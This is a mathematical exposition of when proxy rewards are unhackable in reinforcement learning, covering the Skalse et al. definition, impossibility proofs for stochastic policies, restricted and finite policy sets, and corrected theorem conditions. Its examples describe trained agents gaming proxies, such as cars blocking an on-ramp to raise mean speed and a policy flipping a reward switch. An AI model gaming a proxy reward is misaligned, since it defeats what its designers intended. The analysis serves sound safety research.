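# Unhackable proxy rewards when only the policies an optimizer can reach are compared

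## Proxy rewards, true rewards and the set of policies being compared

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. After each action, the system receives a number, called the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The reward function is the rule that sets these numbers. Designers can seldom write a formula for what they want, such as smooth traffic or a helpful answer, so they train the system on a measurable substitute, called the proxy reward. The true reward is the reward function that would express what the designer wants.

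Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leads to poor results on the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses a highway simulator in which the goal is good traffic flow and the proxy is mean speed. Autonomous cars trained on the proxy block an on-ramp, so other vehicles cannot merge onto the highway.

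*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. The definition compares policies, which are rules for choosing actions, two at a time, so whether a proxy counts as hackable depends heavily on which policies are compared.

### Return and visit counts

The setting is a finite Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice. It has finite sets of states and actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. It also has a reward function R, which assigns a number R(s, a) to each action a in each state s. The environment is everything except the reward function, so a proxy reward and a true reward can share one environment.

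A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, while a stochastic policy may randomize. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes language models in nearly the same terms. The prompt serves as the state, the whole answer is the action, and the policy is the model's distribution over answers.

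The return of a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that it earns on average:

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

One can regroup this sum. Instead of adding up rewards moment by moment, collect all the terms that belong to the same state and action. The factor R(s, a) is common to them. What multiplies it is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, which is the visit count F_π(s, a). Hence

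J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F_π(s, a) = ⟨R, F_π⟩,

where the sum runs over all states and actions. Return is the inner product of two lists of numbers, one that depends only on the reward function and one that depends only on the policy and the environment. In other words, return is linear in visit counts.

For example, a small environment from Skalse and colleagues has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, also 0 and 1, and the action chosen is the next state. Runs start in either state with equal probability, and γ = 0.5. Suppose a policy always chooses action 0. Half of its runs start in state 0 and stay there, so their discounted count for action 0 in state 0 is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. The other half start in state 1 and reach state 0 one step later, so their count is 1. The average is a visit count of 1.5 for action 0 in state 0, and the visit count for action 0 in state 1 is 0.5. If action 0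 earns a reward of 1 in state 0 and 4 in state 1, the return is 1.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.5.

Visit counts always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 here. Some papers call them the occupancy measure, and some rescale them. For example, *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) multiplies them by (1 − γ) so that they form a probability distribution. This rescaling doesn't change how policies are ranked.

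Linearity holds for visit counts but generally fails for action probabilities. In the two-state environment, suppose the system tosses a coin once, at the start, and then chooses action 0 forever or action 1 forever. Its visit counts are the average of the two deterministic policies' counts, which is 0.75 for each action that stays in the current state and 0.25 for each action that leaves it. If it instead tosses the coin at every step, all four counts are 0.5. The two methods give the same counts when there is only one decision to make.

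### Hackable and unhackable pairs

Skalse and colleagues define hackability relative to a policy set Π and an environment. Two reward functions, with returns J₁ and J₂, are hackable if Π contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Such a pair of policies is a reversal. If Π contains no reversal, the reward functions are unhackable. A reward function is trivial on Π if every policy in Π has the same return under it, and two reward functions are equivalent on Π if they order the policies in Π the same way. Equivalent rewards are unhackable, and so is any pair that includes a trivial reward. The question is whether there are other unhackable pairs, in which the proxy leaves something out but is still safe to increase.

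Both inequalities are strict, so two policies with equal returns under either reward do not count as a reversal. On a set without reversals, a change of policy that raises the proxy return cannot lower the true return, but a change that leaves the proxy return unchanged may lower the true return by any amount. The definition is also symmetric, so swapping the proxy and the true reward does not change whether the pair is hackable.

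In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) define reward hacking for a single step of training. An update from one policy to another induces reward hacking if it raises the return under the training reward and lowers it under the intended one. These are the same two inequalities that define hackability, so a pair of rewards is hackable on Π exactly when some update from one policy in Π to another would count as hacking in this sense, whether or not any training run would make it.

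Whether a proxy reward can be hacked depends on the environment as well as the rewards. Opryshko and colleagues use a grid as one of their test environments, where diamonds earn +1 per step and rocks earn −1. The full version contains a switch that changes the observed reward for rocks to +10, although the designer still prefers diamonds. A policy that flips the switch and collects rocks can therefore beat a diamond-collecting policy on the proxy but lose to it on the true reward. A safe version of the grid has no switch, so the two rewards agree on everything the system can do.

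### A robot that cleans three rooms

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the dependence on the policy set with a cleaning robot. The robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and it earns a fixed reward for each room it cleans. It makes a single decision, so there are eight deterministic policies. The owner cares equally about all the rooms, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. One proxy leaves out the kitchen, [1, 1, 0], and another leaves out both the bedroom and the kitchen, [1, 0, 0].

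| Rooms cleaned | True return, [1, 1, 1] | Proxy return, [1, 1, 0] | Proxy return, [1, 0, 0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bedroom, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| attic, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| attic, bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| all three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proxy [1, 0, 0] is hackable. Cleaning the attic alone has proxy return 1 and true return 1, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen has proxy return 0 and true return 2.

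The proxy [1, 1, 0] produces no reversal anywhere in the table. True returns are whole numbers, so if one policy has a higher true return than another, the difference is at least 1. The proxy ignores only the kitchen, which is worth 1, so leaving it out can reduce that advantage to zero but cannot reverse it. Neither reward is trivial, and the two are not equivalent because the proxy separates the bedroom from the kitchen and the true reward does not. They are therefore a non-trivial unhackable pair. The proxy is still imperfect because cleaning all three rooms and skipping the kitchen both have a proxy return of 2, so a robot that optimizes the proxy has no reason to choose the better policy.

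A proxy can also value all rooms equally instead of leaving one out. With true reward [1, 1.5, 2] and proxy [1, 1, 1], the eight policies again contain no reversal, because any two rooms have a higher true value than any one. If the kitchen's true value is 3 instead, there is a reversal, because cleaning the attic and bedroom has a higher proxy return than cleaning only the kitchen (2 against 1) but a lower true return (2.5 against 3).

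Now let the robot randomize. Return to the true reward [1, 1, 1] and the proxy [1, 1, 0], and compare two policies:

- The robot cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and otherwise does nothing. Its proxy return is 0.5 and its true return is 0.5.
- The robot cleans only the kitchen, with certainty. Its proxy return is 0 and its true return is 1.

This is a reversal, so the pair that was unhackable on eight policies is hackable once the robot can randomize. The argument from whole numbers no longer works, because randomizing allows arbitrarily small differences in true return while the kitchen is still worth 1. The same reversal occurs if the robot cleans the attic with any probability p strictly between 0 and 1, since its proxy return p is above the kitchen's 0 and its true return p is below the kitchen's 1. At p = 0.99 the true returns differ by only 0.01, but the definition counts a reversal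 of any size. The blurred proxy fails in the same way. Under the true reward [1, 1.5, 2], cleaning the attic for certain and the bedroom half the time has true return 1.75 and proxy return 1.5, while cleaning only the kitchen has true return 2 and proxy return 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every finite environment, two reward functions are unhackable on the set of all stochastic policies only if they are equivalent or at least one is trivial.

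### Why the definition ignores the path of optimization

Skalse and colleagues knew that no training run visits every stochastic policy. By optimizing they mean running a search process, such as stochastic gradient descent, that produces a sequence of candidate policies and tends towards higher proxy return. They made no assumption about which sequence it produces, because deep reinforcement learning was too poorly understood and its results were often highly random and suboptimal. They could not assume that training would find the best policy for the proxy, or that it would stay among mediocre ones, since a better optimizer sometimes finds something qualitatively new. They cite a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel and exceeded earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. A guarantee that covers every policy still holds when training finds an unexpected one.

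They also considered a weaker assumption, that the proxy return only ever rises during optimization. This doesn't help, because whenever the proxy and true rewards rank two policies in opposite orders, moving from the policy with the lower proxy return to the one with the higher satisfies the assumption. An assumption about the path optimization takes helps only if it rules out some sequences of policies or makes them improbable.

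If almost every interesting pair of rewards is hackable on the full set, then knowing that a particular pair is hackable tells us very little about a particular training run. Skalse and colleagues concede that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that it leaves open whether the policy that training produces is beneficial or harmful. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, optimized proxies with increasing strength in many small environments and found that the true return rose and then fell in only 19.3% of cases, even though any proxy that ordered policies differently from the true reward was hackable on the full set, provided neither reward was trivial.

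Some reversals are more worrying than others. Skalse and colleagues remark that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to stumble on a way to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that such a policy would have a high true return and a low proxy return. Simple policies with the same mismatch do matter, because training may pass through them early, while the proxy still looks reliable, and then move on to worse policies. Skalse and colleagues suggest that future work should weigh reversals by the probability that optimization encounters them.

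An assumption about the optimizer's path can rule out reversals, as the cleaning robot shows. Suppose the robot decides independently whether to clean each room, and training adjusts the three probabilities by following the gradient of the proxy [1, 1, 0]. The probabilities for the attic and the bedroom rise. The probability for the kitchen doesn't affect the proxy, so it stays where it started. Along this path the true return equals the proxy return plus a constant, so no reversal occurs, although the same two rewards are hackable on the set of all stochastic policies. This result depends on the rooms being independent. If time spent in the attic left less time for the kitchen, training could raise the proxy return and lower the true return.

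### Three ways to restrict the policy set

One can restrict the comparison to policies of a certain form, such as deterministic policies, or to a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues show that non-trivial unhackable reward pairs then exist under a mild condition, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects. But many trained systems do not have this form. As Wahi points out, a language model that samples its answers normally gives every possible answer of finite length some positive probability, so it is not deterministic.

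**Restriction by closeness.** One can compare only policies near a given policy, such as a language model before reinforcement learning, but even a small neighbourhood can contain enough stochastic policies for the impossibility result to apply. Laidlaw and colleagues, who regard the definition of unhackability as clearly too restrictive, also change the comparison. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the states and actions that a base policy visits. They say hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy, so reversals between two other policies no longer count.

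The policy set can be restricted to the policies that a training procedure produces. Karwowski and colleagues study steepest ascent through the space of visit counts, which traces a single path. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use human preferences to repair a proxy reward. They prove, under assumptions that include noiseless preferences, that once the resulting policy stops changing, the repaired reward and the true reward are unhackable on a set containing only that policy and a reference policy. The result covers only the comparison between those two policies.

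The reachable set generalizes this last restriction. It contains the policies that a stated optimizer can produce from a stated initial policy within a stated budget, and is usually smaller than the set of policies a network could represent. Wahi stresses this distinction because a network may be able to represent a policy that a particular optimizer cannot reliably find.

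## Policy sets too large for any useful unhackable proxy

The cleaning robot's proxy became hackable once the robot could randomize, and the same happens in many other cases. Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues states that if two rewards are unhackable on a policy set that contains an open set, and neither is trivial there, then they are equivalent there. An open set includes, around each of its policies, every policy that differs from it by sufficiently small changes to the action probabilities. The theorem holds however small the open set is and whatever the transition rule. The set of all stochastic policies contains an open set, such as the policies close to the one that chooses every action with equal probability, so the impossibility result for all stochastic policies follows (Corollary 1).

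### A short argument for policies with memory

Skalse and colleagues begin with an easier case, in which a policy can base its actions on everything that has happened so far. Such a policy can toss a coin once to choose between two plans and then stick to the chosen one, so its return is the average of the two plans' returns, weighted by the odds of the coin.

Suppose two non-trivial rewards are unhackable on this larger set. Among the policies that are best under the first reward, take one that does best under the second. Any policy that beat it on the second reward would be worse on the first, and the two policies would form a reversal, which unhackability rules out. So one policy is best under both rewards, and by the same reasoning one policy is worst under both. Let π_λ follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both returns rise linearly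 from their minimum to their maximum.

Any policy π therefore has the same return as π_α under the first reward for some α, and the same return as π_β under the second reward for some β. If α and β differ, let δ be halfway between them. Then π has a higher return than π_δ under one reward and a lower return under the other, which is a reversal, so α = β for every policy. Each policy's return is thus the same fraction of the way from worst to best under both rewards, so the two rewards rank all policies alike.

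In the example of the robot with true reward [1, 1, 1] and proxy [1, 1, 0], cleaning only the kitchen earns a third of the maximum true return and no proxy return, so α = 1/3 and β = 0. The halfway policy cleans all three rooms with probability 1/6 and otherwise does nothing. Its true return is 0.5, lower than the 1 from cleaning only the kitchen, but its proxy return is 1/3, higher than the kitchen policy's 0.

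This argument fails for policies without memory, which cannot remember the coin toss.

### The proof from visit counts

For policies without memory, Skalse and colleagues work in the space of visit counts, where return is linear. They first have to show that this space has as many dimensions as the space of policies. With |S| states and |A| actions, it takes |S|(|A| − 1) numbers to specify a policy, because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1. There are |S||A| visit counts, but they satisfy one equation per state: the expected discounted visits to a state equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the expected discounted flow into it. This also leaves |S|(|A| − 1) degrees of freedom. In the environment with two states and two actions, both spaces are two-dimensional.

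A policy in an open set gives every action positive probability, because a probability of zero leaves no room for a small decrease. It therefore visits every state, and one can recover it from its visit counts:

π(a|s) = F_π(s, a) / Σ_b F_π(s, b),

where the sum runs over all actions b. Two different policies in the open set thus have different visit counts. A theorem of topology, invariance of domain, states that a continuous map between spaces of equal dimension sends open sets to open sets if it never sends two points to the same place. So an open set of policies has an open set of visit counts (Lemma 1). Starting from any of these policies, one can change the visit counts slightly in any direction that the flow equations permit, and some policy in the set will have the new counts.

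Any point in this open region of visit counts lies on two flat planes, one containing the visit counts with the same true return and the other containing those with the same proxy return. The planes are flat because return is linear, and in the two-state environment they are lines. If the two planes differ, they cross at the point and divide the region around it into four wedges. Both returns are higher than at the point in one wedge and lower in the opposite one, while in each of the other two, one return is higher and the other is lower. Policies exist in all four wedges, so there is a reversal. The two planes must therefore coincide if the rewards are unhackable.

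The last step extends this agreement to the whole policy set, which may include policies far from the open region. Let π and π′ be any two policies in the set with equal true returns, and let f and f′ be their visit counts. Choose a point g in the open region and shrink both towards it:

g + δ(f − g) and g + δ(f′ − g).

For a small enough δ > 0, both points lie in the open region. They differ by δ(f − f′), so their true returns are still equal. Points on the same true-return plane also lie on the same proxy-return plane, so their proxy returns are equal too. Dividing by δ shows that π and π′ have equal proxy returns. The same argument works with the two rewards exchanged, so the rewards have exactly the same ties. Where there is no tie, unhackability rules out opposite rankings, so the two rewards must rank the policies the same way.

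The theorem holds for arbitrarily small open sets, so it also shows where reversals occur. A policy is full-support if it gives every action positive probability in every state. If two non-trivial rewards are not equivalent on the set of all policies, then every neighbourhood of every full-support policy contains a reversal, and the full-support policy can itself be one of the two policies in that reversal.

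### How much equivalent rewards can differ

Equivalence constrains how rewards rank policies, and it leaves some freedom in the numbers. According to a result in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), two rewards order all policies identically if and only if one can turn one into the other by a combination of three operations:

- **Positive scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
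- **Redistribution over next states** applies when the reward also depends on the next state. It changes the payments for particular next states but keeps the expected reward of each action in each state.
- **Potential shaping** assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state.

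Shaping can make two equivalent rewards look quite different. Take the two-state environment with the same rewards as before for action 0, and let action 1 earn nothing. Shaping with Φ(0) = 0 and Φ(1) = 2 changes three of the four rewards:

| State and action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| state 0, action 0 | 1 | 1 |
| state 0, action 1 | 0 | 1 |
| state 1, action 0 | 4 | 2 |
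| state 1, action 1 | 0 | −1 |

Half of the runs start in state 1, so every policy's return falls by exactly 1 and the ranking stays the same.

None of these operations lets a designer leave out something that matters. Skalse and colleagues therefore conclude that if the true reward expresses someone's broad values and the proxy describes only one task, the pair is always hackable. They caution against strong conclusions because their definition of unhackability is so strict.

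### The proof from gradients

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, by Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, gives a different proof, which they developed to study world models. A world model is a system's own model of how its environment responds to actions. They ask when an inaccurate world model ranks two policies in the opposite order from the real environment. The argument about flat planes does not work here because return is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities. Their proof only requires return to be a particular kind of smooth function, and it covers wrong rewards and wrong world models together.

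The starting point is that return is a rational function of the action probabilities, meaning a ratio of two polynomials (Lemma 1 of their paper). The expected return from each state solves a system of linear equations whose coefficients depend linearly on the action probabilities, and Cramer's rule expresses the solution as a ratio of determinants. For the two-state environment one can write the result out. Let p be the probability of action 0 in state 0, and q its probability in state 1. Take the original rewards in the table as the true reward, and let the proxy pay only the 1 for action 0 in state 0. Then

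J_true = (p + 12q − 6pq) / (2 − p + q),

J_proxy = (p + 2pq) / (2 − p + q).

The gradient of a return shows how fast the return changes as each probability rises. At p = q = 0.5, the gradient is (0.25, 3.25) for the true return and (1.25, 0.25) for the proxy return. Raising p and lowering q by equal small amounts therefore raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. For example, going from p = 0.49, q = 0.51 to p = 0.51, q = 0.49 raises the proxy return from 0.49 to 0.51 and lowers the true return from 2.53 to 2.47.

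Lemma 2 generalizes this step. If some direction at some policy in an open set increases one return and decreases the other, then a small step forward and a small step back along that direction give two policies that form a reversal. Such a direction exists whenever both gradients are nonzero and point in different directions. Scaling each gradient to length 1 and subtracting the second from the first gives a direction that increases the first return and decreases the second.

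The remaining possibility is that the two gradients are positively proportional, meaning that they point the same way, wherever both are nonzero on the open set. Lemma 3 states that two non-trivial returns are then equivalent on the whole policy set. Its proof has four steps:

1. A rational function that is zero throughout an open set is zero everywhere on its connected domain. Bhamidipaty and colleagues apply this to a determinant that is zero exactly when the two gradients lie along one line. The gradients therefore lie along one line at every full-support policy.
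2. Neither gradient is ever zero at a full-support policy, because return is a non-constant linear function of visit counts and visit counts determine the policy smoothly. The ratio between the gradients is thus continuous and never zero, so it cannot change sign. It is positive on the open set and hence positive everywhere.
3. The full-support policies with a given true return form a connected set, since in visit counts they are a flat slice of a convex region. One can move between any two of them without changing the true return. The proxy return cannot change along the way either, because its gradient points in the same direction. The proxy return therefore depends only on the true return, and it increases with it.
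4. Policies that give some actions zero probability are limits of full-support policies, so the same ranking extends to them by continuity.

For rewards, this gives the same theorem as the proof from visit counts, but it also relates reversals to quantities computable at a single policy. At p = q = 0.5, a small step along the proxy gradient raises p, q and the true return. The reversal lies in a different direction from the one gradient ascent takes.

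### Near-optimal and nearly deterministic policies

A designer who considers only the policies that a competent learning algorithm would produce may still not exclude the troublesome ones. Skalse and colleagues consider two such restrictions in their Corollary 2, and both of the resulting policy sets still contain an open set.

The first set contains the policies whose return is within some ε > 0 of the maximum. We can find an open set inside it by starting from an optimal policy and making it choose a random action with a very small probability. Return changes continuously with the policy, so the new policy and every policy close enough to it stay within ε of the maximum.

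The second set contains the policies that, in every state, give some action a probability of at least δ, where δ is below 1. Take a deterministic policy and let it explore: with probability ε it draws one of the |A| actions uniformly at random, and otherwise it acts as before. The favoured action then has probability

1 − ε + ε/|A|.

The favoured action's probability must be above δ, which holds for any ε strictly between 0 and 1 − δ. The appendix by Skalse and colleagues requires δ < ε < 1, as does the workshop version of the paper, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. That inequality appears to be a mistake. With δ = 0.9 and two actions, it would allow ε = 0.95, which gives the favoured action a probability of only 0.525. Setting ε = 0.05 gives 0.975, which leaves room for small changes in both directions. The corollary is correct if the condition is changed to 0 < ε < 1 − δ.

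The robot shows how much such a reversal can cost. Its true reward is again [1, 1, 1] and its proxy [1, 1, 0].

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| all three rooms with probability 0.95, otherwise attic and kitchen | 1.95 | 2.95 |
| attic and bedroom, with certainty | 2 | 2 |

Both policies are within 0.05 of the best possible proxy return, and both choose one action at least 95% of the time. Moving from the upper policy to the lower one raises the proxy return by 0.05 and lowers the true return by 0.95. A little randomness can break the proxy's tie between cleaning every room and skipping the kitchen in favour of the worse policy.

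The result is milder if "near-optimal" means near-optimal under the true reward. Reversals still exist, but none can lower the true return by more than ε, because every policy in the set is within ε of the best. But to use this restriction, a designer would already have to know which policies are good.

### Policies close to a reference policy

Suppose the policy set consists of all policies whose action probabilities each differ from those of a reference policy π₀ by at most some r > 0. This set contains an open set almost by definition. This holds even if π₀ is deterministic, because mixing in a little randomness gives a full-support policy that is still within the limit.

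A common alternative is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a policy π in state s it is

D(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a|s) ln( π(a|s) / π₀(a|s) ),

where the sum runs over the actions. It is zero only if the two policies agree in that state. It is infinite if π sometimes takes an action that π₀ never takes.

Suppose π₀ has full support and the policy set contains every policy whose KL divergence from π₀ is at most κ in each state. Since ln x is never more than x − 1,

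D(π‖π₀) ≤ Σ (π(a|s) − π₀(a|s))² / π₀(a|s).

If m is the smallest probability that π₀ gives to any action, then changing every probability by at most r keeps the divergence at or below |A|r²/m. The set therefore contains every policy whose probabilities all differ from π₀'s by less than √(κm/|A|). These policies include an open set, so Theorem 1 applies however small κ is. A tighter limit makes the reversals smaller, which helps someone who tolerates small ones, but does not remove them.

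For example, suppose the reference robot cleans each room independently with probability 0.5. Its proxy return is 1 and its true return is 1.5. Raising the attic's probability to 0.51 and lowering the kitchen's to 0.48 increases the proxy return to 1.01 but reduces the true return to 1.49. The KL divergence is about 0.001. Comparing every policy only with the reference would not help, because the reference is one of the two policies in this reversal.

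A KL limit allows more unhackable proxies if the reference policy never takes certain actions. Every policy within the limit must also avoid those actions, at least in the states where the limit applies, so the two rewards can disagree about them freely. If the reference robot never cleans the kitchen, [1, 1, 1] and [1, 1, 0] are equivalent, because no allowed policy earns the kitchen reward. But the same theorem then applies to the smaller environment without the excluded actions, so the two rewards must rank all the remaining policies the same way.

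### Finite environments and Markov rewards

Both proofs assume finitely many states and actions, with at least two actions and every state reachable. They also assume Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave continuous and partially observed environments to future work. They note that solving the continuous case may also solve the partially observed one, because one can treat the system's beliefs about the hidden state as a continuous state.

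A language model can satisfy these assumptions. If its vocabulary is finite and the length of prompts and answers is limited, there are finitely many possible prompts and answers. A reward for the whole answer is Markov because the answer counts as a single action. The theorem then applies if the policy set lets the probabilities of all answers vary independently. A network with far fewer parameters than there are answer probabilities cannot vary them all independently, so the set of policies it can represent need not contain an open set.

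The theorem also doesn't cover finite policy sets, or infinite ones that contain no open set. Skalse and colleagues construct two such infinite sets, each consisting of a line segment of policies and one policy outside it. The same pair of rewards is unhackable on one set and hackable on the other.

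## Deterministic policies and other finite sets

Theorem 2 of Skalse and colleagues covers finite policy sets, such as the deterministic policies of a finite environment. It states that if at least two policies in the set have different visit counts, then every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable with it and not equivalent to it. The proof shows where this condition on visit counts is slightly too weak.

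### The first preference to become a tie

The true reward R is a list of numbers, one for each action in each state. The reward −R ranks all policies in the opposite order. As R changes gradually into −R, returns change continuously, so every policy that was strictly better than another must tie with it before becoming worse.

Because a finite set has finitely many pairs of policies, there is a first moment, as the reward changes, when some strict preference becomes a tie. The reward at that moment is the proxy. The proxy and the true reward are unhackable because the proxy reverses none of the true reward's preferences, but they are not equivalent because the proxy has a tie where the true reward has a strict preference. An open set may have no such first moment, because it contains pairs of policies whose returns differ by arbitrarily little, and some of these preferences may reverse as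 soon as the reward changes.

The two-state environment, in which the action chosen is the next state, gives an example. Let π₀₁ be the policy that takes action 0 in state 0 and action 1 in state 1, and name the other three deterministic policies in the same way. Let the true reward be [[0, 3], [2, 1.1]], with one row per state and one column per action. The returns of π₀₀, π₀₁, π₁₁ and π₁₀ are then 1, 1.1, 3.15 and 5. Lowering the reward for action 1 in state 1 to 1 reduces the return of π₀₁ to 1, which ties it with π₀₀. Lowering that reward further, to 0.9, puts π₀₁ below π₀₀. The proxy that produces the tie, [[0, 3], [2, 1]], is unhackable with respect to the true reward on these four policies.

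The path from R to −R must also avoid trivial rewards, or the first tie might be between all the policies at once. The straight path fails because it passes through the reward that is zero everywhere. A detour exists if the trivial rewards form a subspace with at least two dimensions fewer than the space of all rewards. Similarly, in three-dimensional space, a path can go around a line but must cross an infinite plane to reach the other side.

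### Visit counts on a single line

Skalse and colleagues argue that two different visit-count vectors are enough to guarantee those two missing dimensions. In May 2026, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* showed that they are not. A reward is trivial if all policies have the same return, whatever that return is, so only differences between visit counts matter. Two policies π and π′ have a single difference, and a reward is trivial on them exactly when

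⟨R, F_π′ − F_π⟩ = 0.

When a single equation defines the trivial rewards, they form a hyperplane, with one dimension fewer than the space of all rewards. R and −R lie on opposite sides of it, so every path between them crosses it.

With exactly two policies, the failure is easy to see without geometry. For π₀₀ and π₀₁ in the two-state environment, the difference in return is

J(π₀₁) − J(π₀₀) = R(1, 1) − ½R(0, 0) − ½R(1, 0).

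If this number is zero, the reward is trivial on the pair. Otherwise, its sign determines which policy ranks higher. Two non-trivial rewards therefore either rank the policies the same way, which makes them equivalent, or in opposite orders, which makes them hackable. The same holds when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare a trained policy only with its reference policy.

A longer list of policies can have the same problem. Suppose a robot cleans the attic with probability 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and never cleans anything else. The visit counts of these eleven policies lie on one line. Under any reward, the return rises steadily along the line, falls steadily or stays constant, so again there is no non-trivial unhackable pair.

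The corrected theorem requires that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. There are then three policies whose visit counts differ in two independent directions, so the space of trivial rewards has at least two fewer dimensions than the space of all rewards. The rest of the original proof works unchanged. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes the correction as minor.

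The exception to the theorem is very minor for deterministic policies. Skalse and colleagues show that if a reward is 0 for the actions a deterministic policy takes and −1 for all others, the only optimal policies are that policy and those that differ from it only in states it never visits. The deterministic policy's visit counts are therefore a corner of the region of possible visit counts, and no three corners lie on one line. The theorem fails for deterministic policies only if they have just two distinct sets of visit counts, as when a robot decides once whether to clean one room.

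The theorem also depends on being able to choose any numbers as rewards. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a finite set of policies on which no comparable result holds for world models. The example has two states and two actions, with a reward of 1 for action 0 in state 0 and for action 1 in state 1. Under any transition rule, π₀₁ earns 1 at every step, π₁₀ earns nothing, and π₀₀ has a return strictly in between. All world models therefore rank these three policies the same way, so any two world models are equivalent on this set.

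### Simplifications

Skalse and colleagues also study a stricter relation, which fits the idea of a proxy as a simpler version of the true reward. A proxy is a simplification of the true reward on a policy set if it meets three conditions:

- It never reverses a strict preference of the true reward.
- It keeps every tie.
- It turns at least one strict preference into a tie.

For the cleaning robot, [1, 1, 1] is a simplification of [1, 1.5, 2], since it only removes distinctions between rooms. The proxy [1, 1, 0] and the true reward [1, 1, 1] are unhackable on the eight deterministic policies, but the proxy is not a simplification of the true reward, because it separates the bedroom from the kitchen when the true reward ties them.

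A simplification can leave open which of two policies is better. The two-state proxy [[0, 3], [2, 1]] simplifies both the true reward whose last entry is 1.1 and the one whose last entry is 0.9. These rewards disagree about whether π₀₀ or π₀₁ is better, but the proxy ties the two policies, so a designer who is unsure which reward is right can use it under either.

Theorem 3 gives a test for whether a non-trivial simplification exists. It works as follows, with one correction to the published count:

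1. Group the policies in the finite set by their true return.
2. Within each group, subtract the visit counts of one policy from those of the others. Let k be the number of linearly independent vectors among all these differences, taken across all groups.
3. Let D be the number of linearly independent differences between the visit counts of any policies in the set.
4. A non-trivial simplification exists if and only if k ≤ D − 2.

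D measures how varied the policies are. If we ignore constants that raise every return equally, D numbers determine a reward's returns on the whole set. Each of the k differences is a direction in which the true return does not change, and the return under a simplification must not change in that direction either. This leaves D − k numbers free, one of which is always the scale of the true reward. If nothing else is free, the only available rewards are multiples of the true reward. A positive multiple is equivalent to it, a negative multiple reverses it, and zero is trivial. If at least one more number is free, we can move continuously from the true reward R to −R without breaking any ties or passing through a trivial reward, and the first reward on that path with a new tie is a simplification.

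Skalse and colleagues count independent visit-count vectors instead of independent differences between them. Because visit counts always sum to 1/(1 − γ), this gives D + 1, which is one too high. For two policies with different returns, k is 0 and the published count is 2, so the published test wrongly implies that a non-trivial simplification exists. The only possible simplification ties the two policies, which makes the reward trivial. Their Corollary 3 fails in the same case. It states that a non-trivial simplification exists whenever a set has at least two policies and all true returns differ. The corollary holds if we add the condition from the corrected Theorem 2, that the visit counts do not lie on one line.

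### All the rankings of four policies

In the two-state environment one can find every simplification. Four policies have 24 possible orders without ties. Skalse and colleagues computed that rewards can produce only 12 of them. One reason is that the four returns satisfy

J(π₀₀) + J(π₁₁) = 1.5 J(π₀₁) + 0.5 J(π₁₀)

under every reward. No reward can therefore rank both π₀₀ and π₁₁ above both of the other policies.

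The number 12 also has a geometric explanation. Here D = 2, so apart from constants, each reward is a point in a plane. For each of the six pairs of policies, the rewards that tie the pair form a line through the origin. The six lines divide the plane into 12 wedges, one for each possible order without ties. A reward inside a wedge is unhackable only with trivial rewards, equivalent rewards, and rewards on the wedge's two edges. So each of these orders has exactly two non-trivial simplifications.

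Both appear if we change only the reward for action 1 in state 1:

| Reward for action 1 in state 1 | π₀₀ | π₀₁ | π₁₁ | π₁₀ | Relation to the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 2.85 | 5 | hackable |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | simplification |
| 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 3.15 | 5 | the true reward |
| 7/3 | 1 | 2.33 | 5 | 5 | simplification |
| 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 5.25 | 5 | hackable |

Neither simplification allows a second tie. For the proxy in the second row, k = 1 and D = 2, so the corrected test rules out further simplification. The published count of 3 would allow a further simplification, which contradicts the paper's own computation for this environment.

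### One per cent of exploration

Now let π₀₀ explore a little. In state 0 it takes action 1 with probability 0.01, and in state 1 it still always takes action 0. Its expected discounted number of visits is about 1.493 to state 0 and 0.507 to state 1. It takes action 1 in state 0 about 0.015 times, at a reward of 3, and action 0 in state 1 about 0.507 times, at a reward of 2. Its return is therefore

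0.015 × 3 + 0.507 × 2 ≈ 1.06.

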